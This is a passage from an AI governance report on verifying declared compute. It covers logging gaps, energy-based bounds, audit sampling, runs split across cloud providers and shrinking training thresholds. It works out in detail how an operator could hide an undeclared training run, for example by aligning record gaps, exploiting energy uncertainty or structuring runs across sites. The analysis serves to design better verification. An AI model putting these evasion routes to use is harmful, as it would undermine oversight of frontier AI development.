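The verifier should assume a high utilization when it converts declared operations into computing time. If it assumes 40% and the operator achieves 50%, the operator finishes the declared work early and can use the remaining time for undeclared work. But a high assumption creates false alarms. If the cluster does only declared work all year at 40% utilization and the verifier assumes 50%, the declared operations account for only 80% of the year. The other 73 days would be enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations.

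To rule out even one such run, the verifier must assume a utilization at most about three percentage points above the true figure. For a run of 10²⁵ the margin is 0.3 points (own calculations). Such accuracy is hard to achieve because many things affect a cluster's speed. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the throughput of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which at 40% utilization is 0.4 to 0.8 points. They suggest estimating the best utilization achievable in practice and helping honest operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

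The second method estimates how many operations the chips carried out, using power and other measurements, and compares the estimate with the declared number. The two numbers differ even at an honest facility, because chips often repeat calculations during training instead of keeping the results in memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier accepts that ratio for a year's work and the declared jobs repeated no calculations, the operator could hide a third of the cluster's operations, about 4 × 10²⁶ (own calculation). The verifier could forbid repetition, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference normally involves no repeated calculations.

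In the third method, the verifier counts the chip-hours in which the power draw or data traffic matched the pattern expected from a declared job, which avoids both conversions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested this kind of comparison on one processor and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which a model was generating answers. On a cluster that only generated answers, these false flags alone would leave 0.6% of the year unexplained, which is three-quarters of the time that a run of 10²⁵ operations needs (own calculation). Baker and colleagues add that an operator might be able to finish a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, and they call for research on whether this is feasible.

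### How large a gap can be

A run that falls entirely within a gap in the records can never appear in the sample. The sampling formulas therefore apply only to the recorded part of the year, and the verifier needs a separate limit on the unrecorded part.

For the example cluster, that limit follows from the run times calculated earlier. A run of 10²⁵ operations fits into gaps totaling 0.79% of the year, and one of 10²⁶ into gaps totaling 7.9%. These figures assume 40% utilization, but the verifier doesn't know how efficiently the chips worked during the gaps, so the table also uses the earlier figures of 50% for typical training and 90% as the highest for AI chips (own calculations).

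| Utilization during the gaps | Gaps that can hold 10²⁵ operations | Gaps that can hold 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69 hours (0.79%) | 29 days (7.9%) |
| 50% | 56 hours (0.63%) | 23 days (6.3%) |
| 90% | 31 hours (0.35%) | 13 days (3.5%) |

Larger facilities need more complete records. A million chips at 40% utilization can perform 10²⁵ operations in seven hours, so the records would have to cover more than 99.92% of the year. For 10,000 chips, they would have to cover 92.1% (own calculations).

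A verifier should track how many chips lack records at the same time, and for how long, as well as the total missing time, because the chips in a training run have to work together. Suppose the logs lack an average of 69 hours per chip each year. If the missing hours fall at different times on different chips, so that the set of unrecorded chips keeps changing, an operator would find it hard to run anything large on them. If the whole facility goes unrecorded for the same 69 hours, or 793 particular chips have no records all year, the run fits easily (own calculation).

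### Honest reasons for lost time

Training on large clusters is interrupted often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during the 54-day training period mentioned earlier, more than eight a day. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change settings. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unplanned ones. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time.

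A more recent run lost more. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 77.0% of a 21.9-day pretraining run was spent on training steps that contributed to the final model, a share it calls "goodput". The remaining time, about five days, went to interruptions, recovery and discarded work. Goodput was 81.3% and 86.1% in two later stages of training.

A training run can lose progress without leaving a gap in the records, because the chips may have been running during much of the lost time and a complete log would show the failed steps and restarts. But an operator that declares only the steps leading to the finished model would leave 23% of the chip time unexplained. Over a year, that is enough for 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations on the example cluster (own calculation). The operator therefore has to declare the failed steps and restarts too, and keep enough data for the verifier to re-execute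 some of them.

Chips also spend time out of service. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures in Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, estimates that each server was available 99.5% of the time, with a failure every 67 hours and about 20 minutes to return it to service. The remaining 0.5% is 44 hours a year, which is between the 31 and 69 hours in the table. New equipment can be out of service much more often. On the platform described in *SIGMA* (2025), which served large training jobs on about 1,700 to 2,100 AI chips, availability was 86.3% in the first month and 98.3% in the last, about five months later. Even at 98.3%, downtime over a year would be twice as long as a run of 10²⁵ operations would need on the example cluster (own calculation).

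Monitoring sometimes fails while the chips keep working. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes how readings from Nvidia's standard monitoring software go missing when a driver resets, a processor drops out of the system or the software that passes on the readings has a fault. These gaps are not random. The software may keep reporting normal values for the remaining processors while the affected ones silently disappear from the data, so a verifier who checks only the values received could mistake the record for a complete one. To find the gaps, the verifier needs a list of every processor that should have reported in each window.

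Engineers often fill such gaps with estimates. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system for predicting processor failures that takes readings once a minute and replaces missing ones by drawing a straight line between their neighbors. This is reasonable for predicting failures, but a verifier can't accept it, because a line between two quiet readings would hide any activity between them. The system also stores the number of genuine readings in each window, which a verifier would need at a minimum.

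### What to do about a missing hour

The safest assumption about a missing hour is that the chips spent it training at the highest plausible utilization. US air-pollution rules take a similar approach to missing measurements of sulfur dioxide. The eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires operators to calculate the percentage of time for which they have valid data. The lower this percentage, the less favorable the substitute values, which gives operators a reason to keep their monitors working. Under the eCFR, an operator with data for 80% to 90% of the time must fill each missing hour with the highest hourly concentration from the previous 720 hours of valid monitoring. At higher availability, a gap of more than eight hours receives the 95th percentile of those 720 hours, or the average of the hours just before and after the gap if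 that is higher.

If records were missing for 5% of the year on the example cluster and the verifier assumed 90% utilization, it would add 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to the operator's account, and the operator could not show that it had stayed below a limit of 10²⁶. If the verifier assumed 40% utilization, it would add 6.3 × 10²⁵, and the operator could still show that it had stayed below 10²⁶, but not below 10²⁵ (own calculations). The operator might be honest, so this treatment works best if the operator has a chance to explain the gap.

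The most useful explanation for a gap in one record is a second record covering the same period. If a workload log stops for six hours and the verifier's own meter shows that the servers drew no power, the chips were off. If the meter shows normal power, the servers were running something, and the operator has to show what it was. Two records that each cover 99% of the year would both be missing for only about 53 minutes a year if their gaps were independent (own calculation). But one power or network failure can interrupt both records, and an operator hiding a training run would try to make the gaps coincide.

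A rule could also treat any gap above a fixed limit as a breach, so that the verifier needn't prove that a run took place. On the example cluster, a limit of 0.3% would be below the smallest gap in the table. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

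A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter. It says verification would probably require inspectors to monitor chips continuously on site, or operators to switch the chips off until better technology exists. It favors keeping the chips running under supervision, on the grounds that tracking them and checking their use is feasible. It also notes that armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse monitoring of their data centers, and it allows less invasive methods at sensitive sites, at the risk that other parties find this unfair.

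### Why one energy total fits many amounts of computation

An electricity meter is easier to keep running than a workload log, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, examines how far the energy total can fill gaps in the log. The total sets only a weak limit on how much computing was done, because operations differ in how much energy they use. For example, 1,000 joules are enough for 10¹⁵ operations at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, but only half as many at two picojoules each.

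On an Nvidia A100, measured energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. The number format made the largest difference, with the most energy-intensive format using 13.5 times as much as the least, since a calculation with 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than one with 8-bit numbers. The values of the numbers changed energy use by a factor of almost two, and where the chip stored them changed it by 4%. The researchers could not vary the chip's voltage, but estimated that it could change energy use by a further factor of 1.5. The operator controls all four factors, which an outside meter does not measure.

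Their calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran, in the declared format. The verifier raises an alarm only if the energy exceeds the most that the declared work could have needed, plus the highest plausible overhead for cooling, leakage and idling. If the declared work needed less than that, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ ((highest − lowest cost per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

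The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express both limits as a share of capacity, meaning what the chip could do at its theoretical top speed in the declared format. If h is the share that the declared work takes up, their measurements for 16-bit declared work give these limits, rounded:

- From the energy total: 2.14 × h + 0.26
- From the available time: 2 × (1 − h)

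The first limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about its energy. The second falls, and reaches zero when declared work fills the whole capacity. It includes a factor of 2 because an A100's top speed is twice as high with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where the hidden share is 1.16, so in the worst case the chip could secretly perform more operations than its entire capacity in the declared format. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues consider highly likely for training a leading model, the worst case is 0.66.

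1.16 is an upper limit, because it combines the values most favorable to the operator, and a single run may not be able to reach them all. To test how much hidden work is achievable, the researchers compared pairs of runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work in ten seconds and used nearly the same energy, but one also did hidden work. Hidden work of up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity passed the energy check. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

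### What more information adds

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far extra information would lower the limit. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-executing it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
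| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a realistic language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never as low as a cold chip's | 0.059 |

Re-execution lowers the limit substantially, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed and voltage at which the operator's chips ran. No method for determining these is ready to use, and without one the limit stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's and operator's hardware differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which would support an even lower limit. But if chips from different makers differed by 0.2 picojoules per operation, the limit would be about 0.54. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is hiding, which the verifier can't check with a meter. In the final row, overhead accounts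 for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty, and measuring it directly would lower the limit to 0.030.

All these figures come from the built-in energy counters of single chips. A meter at a real facility would also record cooling and power conversion losses, which adds uncertainty, and the operator could choose how to distribute declared work among thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole facility.

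If the most restrictive figure did hold for the 100,000-chip cluster, the energy total would not rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations. At its theoretical top speed the cluster could perform 3.15 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, and 0.059 of that is about 1.9 × 10²⁶. With directly measured overhead, the amount that could be hidden would be about 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold but more than nine times 10²⁵ (own calculations).

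Energy totals could still force a hidden run to take longer. If the verifier checks each day's total separately, the operator can hide at most 5.1 × 10²³ operations a day under the same restrictions. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take at least 196 days instead of 29, and one of 10²⁵ at least 20 days instead of three. Three randomly chosen days would have a 90% chance of including at least one day of the 196-day run (own calculations). But the run would use only a small part of the cluster's capacity each day, so it would be harder to recognize in the facility's power record.

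## Runs split across providers, and runs that get shorter each year

Most of the calculations so far concern a single data center. An operator could split an undeclared run among several, so that each site's records cover only part of it. Governance researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer into sums too small to report. Runs also get smaller without any deception, because better training methods reduce the number of operations needed each year to train a model of a given ability.

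### Adding up the parts

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider a developer who rents chips from cloud companies. The developer can use one provider after another, transferring the partly trained weights each time. Seferis and Fist regard this as the easiest and cheapest way to split a run because the training itself hardly changes. The developer can also rent from several providers at once and have the sites exchange updates over the internet.

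Their detection method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs.
- Providers can measure each workload's chips, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large workloads to each other or to a central regulator, perhaps with code numbers in place of names.
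- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months, since a model that takes three years or more would be out of date.

Providers already collect most of this information, according to Seferis and Fist, but they share only part of it, and sharing it worldwide would require governments to cooperate.

The method has four steps:

1. Each provider compares every workload with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above any of them as potential training. So does any workload that the customer declares as training.
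2. For each customer and every possible stretch of time, the regulator adds up the flagged workloads that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two groups.
4. If a total exceeds the legal limit on operations, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, the regulator inspects the customer.

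For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging individual workloads from 10²⁴ operations, so a customer would need to split the run into more than 100 parts to stay below that threshold. Running such small parts in sequence is impractical because a customer who also stays below the speed threshold needs at least three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, however many parts there are.

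They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They base this on the method's design and report no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

### Each provider must recognize training

The speed threshold would flag many honest customers. A run of 10²⁶ operations over three years needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is the theoretical speed of about 1,060 H100s. Anyone who rents more than that would face an inspection, even if they only serve a finished model. The nearly 4 million data-center chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 would be enough for about 3,800 such customers (own calculations). Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect that only a few companies will be able to afford frontier training.

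Inspecting fewer customers requires each provider to recognize training on its own machines. Seferis and Fist point out that the public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. The processor-level detectors described earlier identify about 99% of ordinary training windows, but as few as 43% when the training is disguised in an unfamiliar way. If each of four providers has an independent 90% chance of recognizing its part of a run, the regulator gets the full total only 66% of the time. If one of four equal parts is missing, the remaining total still exceeds the limit as long as the whole run was more than a third above the limit (own calculations).

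Seferis and Fist say their method fails when the parts of a run train in parallel with almost no communication. The experiments they cite reduced communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers with eight chips each and models of up to a billion weights. Seferis and Fist expect even a 1,000-fold reduction to leave visible traffic at frontier scale, and the exchanges would come at regular intervals.

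The traffic's visibility depends on what else the site does. Suppose a run makes 100,000 updates to a one-terabyte model, and each site normally sends out a full copy after every update. Cutting this traffic 500-fold leaves 200 terabytes per site over the whole run. That would stand out at a site that otherwise sends nothing, but it is about 0.2% of what Cankaya and colleagues' inference cluster of 100,000 processors would send in a month (own calculation).

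*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that new algorithms make it significantly more feasible to split a run among sites working in parallel, but that it is unclear how likely anyone is to try. Providers might notice such a run from the volume of data and the internet addresses involved, though this would be hard unless they shared information. The paper also found that work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads was progressing too slowly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, and frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if this trend continues.

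Seferis and Fist also trust the cloud provider, which has no part in the violation in the case they consider. If the data center operator is itself under suspicion, its reports need the same protection as any other record.

### Four sites, one sampling plan

Under simple random sampling, pauses don't help the operator, because only the total active time counts. Splitting the run among sites matters if a separate auditor plans for each site. Suppose four equal data centers each keep complete daily records, for a total of 1,460 site-days a year (a site-day is one day's record from one site). An undeclared run needs one site's chips for 30 days, and the detector is perfect. The table gives the exact number of site-days to audit if the verifier draws them at random from all four sites (own calculations).

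| How the operator divides the run | Active site-days | Share of all site-days | Site-days for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days at one site | 30 | 2.1% | 107 |
| 7 or 8 days at each site in turn | 30 | 2.1% | 107 |
| A quarter of each site's chips, for the same 30 days | 120 | 8.2% | 27 |

In the second row, an auditor who opened 26 days at one site, expecting a 30-day run, would have only a 41% chance of catching a 7-day part. To have a 90% chance at each site separately, the auditors would have to open 102 days per site, or 408 in total. If they plan together and count a finding at any site as a detection, 27 days per site, or 108 in total, give them at least a 90% chance of catching the run no matter how the operator divides the 30 days (own calculations).

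The figure of 27 site-days in the last row depends on a detector recognizing a run as easily on a quarter of a site's chips as on all of them. This is doubtful for a facility meter, since Kimpson and colleagues tested theirs on main jobs that made up 90% of a site's AI load at its peak. If sensitivity fell to 25%, the verifier would need 111 site-days by the simple formula, and the advantage would disappear (own calculation).

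Finding one part of a run doesn't show how large the whole run was. If the rules require operators to declare all training, one undeclared part is a violation. If they exempt smaller runs, the verifier must also find the other parts, and sampling 27 days per site has only about a 4% chance of hitting all four (own calculation). A better response to the first finding is to open many more windows at every site. Hashes of the weights would also help link the parts, because when a run moves between sites, each part starts with the weights that the previous one ended with.

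The plan must also include every site. If one of the four is in a country that refuses audits, the operator can do the whole run there, and sampling at the other three will not reveal it.

### Six times fewer operations each year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly training becomes more efficient. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score to the size of the training run:

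capability = k × ln(operations) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because each generation used the same training recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

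The table applies this rate to a run that at first takes 30 days, assuming the operator keeps the same cluster. We calculated the windows with the exact formula for a perfect detector.

| When the run takes place | Run length | Day-long windows for 90% | One-hour windows for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 days | 26 | 27 |
| A year later | 5 days | 134 | 166 |
| Two years later | 20 hours | 329, if it falls within one day | 952 |

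After one year, a verifier who uses day-long windows has to open more than a third of the year's records. With one-hour windows, the verifier opens only about a week of records, but the number of windows still grows roughly sixfold each year. The permissible gaps in the records shrink at the same rate. A 20-hour run fits into gaps totaling 0.23% of the year, which is less than half the downtime of the servers in *Story of Two GPUs* (own calculations).

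The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama generations, Ho and colleagues found rates from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year, and they are suspicious of the highest estimates, which come from Llama 3.1. A year later, the verifier would still need 27 one-hour windows with no progress, 83 at the threefold rate that Seferis and Fist cite from earlier research, and 1,328 at the 50-fold rate, which would shorten the run to about 14 hours (own calculations). Progress was slower in the past. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

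Smaller runs may also benefit less from algorithmic improvements. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little or not at all at small scales and help more as runs grow. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of improvement at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varies. If gains do depend on scale, a rate measured on leading models overstates how quickly a small hidden run can catch up. The operator also has to know the new methods, which companies may keep secret.

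Larger clusters shorten runs further. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If an operator's cluster grew at that rate for a year while efficiency improved sixfold, the 30-day run would then take two days, and the verifier would need 410 one-hour windows (own calculation).

### Lower thresholds

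This progress doesn't affect a legal limit stated in operations. On the example cluster of 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations will still take 29 days next year. But a model that required such a run this year may soon require a much smaller one, which the rules don't cover.

This has already happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published data on their training in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). A verifier enforcing a limit at that level would have found no violation in most of these runs, even with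 a perfect audit.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation, because developers outside the monitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. A reply to backslashN by Vladimir Nesov is less pessimistic. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, so the most capable ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. By Nesov's own rough estimates, even with the latest improvements, matching Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶.

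Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold. The table compares the window counts calculated earlier with the time each reduction would gain, assuming 40% utilization and sixfold progress a year. The last column is for a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train (own calculations).

| Threshold in operations | H100s that reach it in 30 days | One-hour windows for 90% on 100,000 chips | Time until the model falls below the threshold |
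|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 28 | – |
| 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 287 | 15 months |
| 10²⁴ | 960 | 2,455 | 31 months |

Each tenfold reduction in the threshold adds about 15 months and requires about ten times as many windows. It also means covering smaller data centers, since a site with 960 chips could cross the lowest threshold in a month. Seferis and Fist's method would cover even smaller workloads. If providers always flag workloads at a hundredth of the legal limit, a limit of 10²⁵ operations means flagging workloads of 10²³, which 96 H100s can complete in 30 days (own calculation). *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* had already recommended monitoring computing below the reporting threshold, partly to detect structuring.

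*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests a way to lower the threshold without burdening small companies. Its proposed rules would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue and spending conditions suit rules about safety testing and disclosure, but a search for undeclared runs can't rely on them, because an operator who hides a run can also hide what it spent.

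The Anthropic framework adds that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. A regulator can test a declared model against such a threshold, but not a model it doesn't know about. A power record doesn't show how capable a model will be, so a verifier would still need a minimum run size to plan its sampling.

That minimum is becoming harder to choose because models can improve substantially after pretraining, the first and traditionally longest stage of training. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later versions gained from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining once made up 90–99% of training computation,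 but developers now rely heavily on later stages, which current rules often don't count.

An operator who already has a pretrained model would need to hide only these later stages. If these stages took a tenth of the computation of a 30-day run, they would last three days on the same cluster, and the verifier would have to audit 196 days of the year for a 90% chance of catching them (own calculation). Heavier use of reinforcement learning makes these stages longer, so a random window is more likely to overlap them. But the model spends part of that time generating answers, which is inference, so a detector that looks for the steady pattern of pretraining may not recognize every window that overlaps them.
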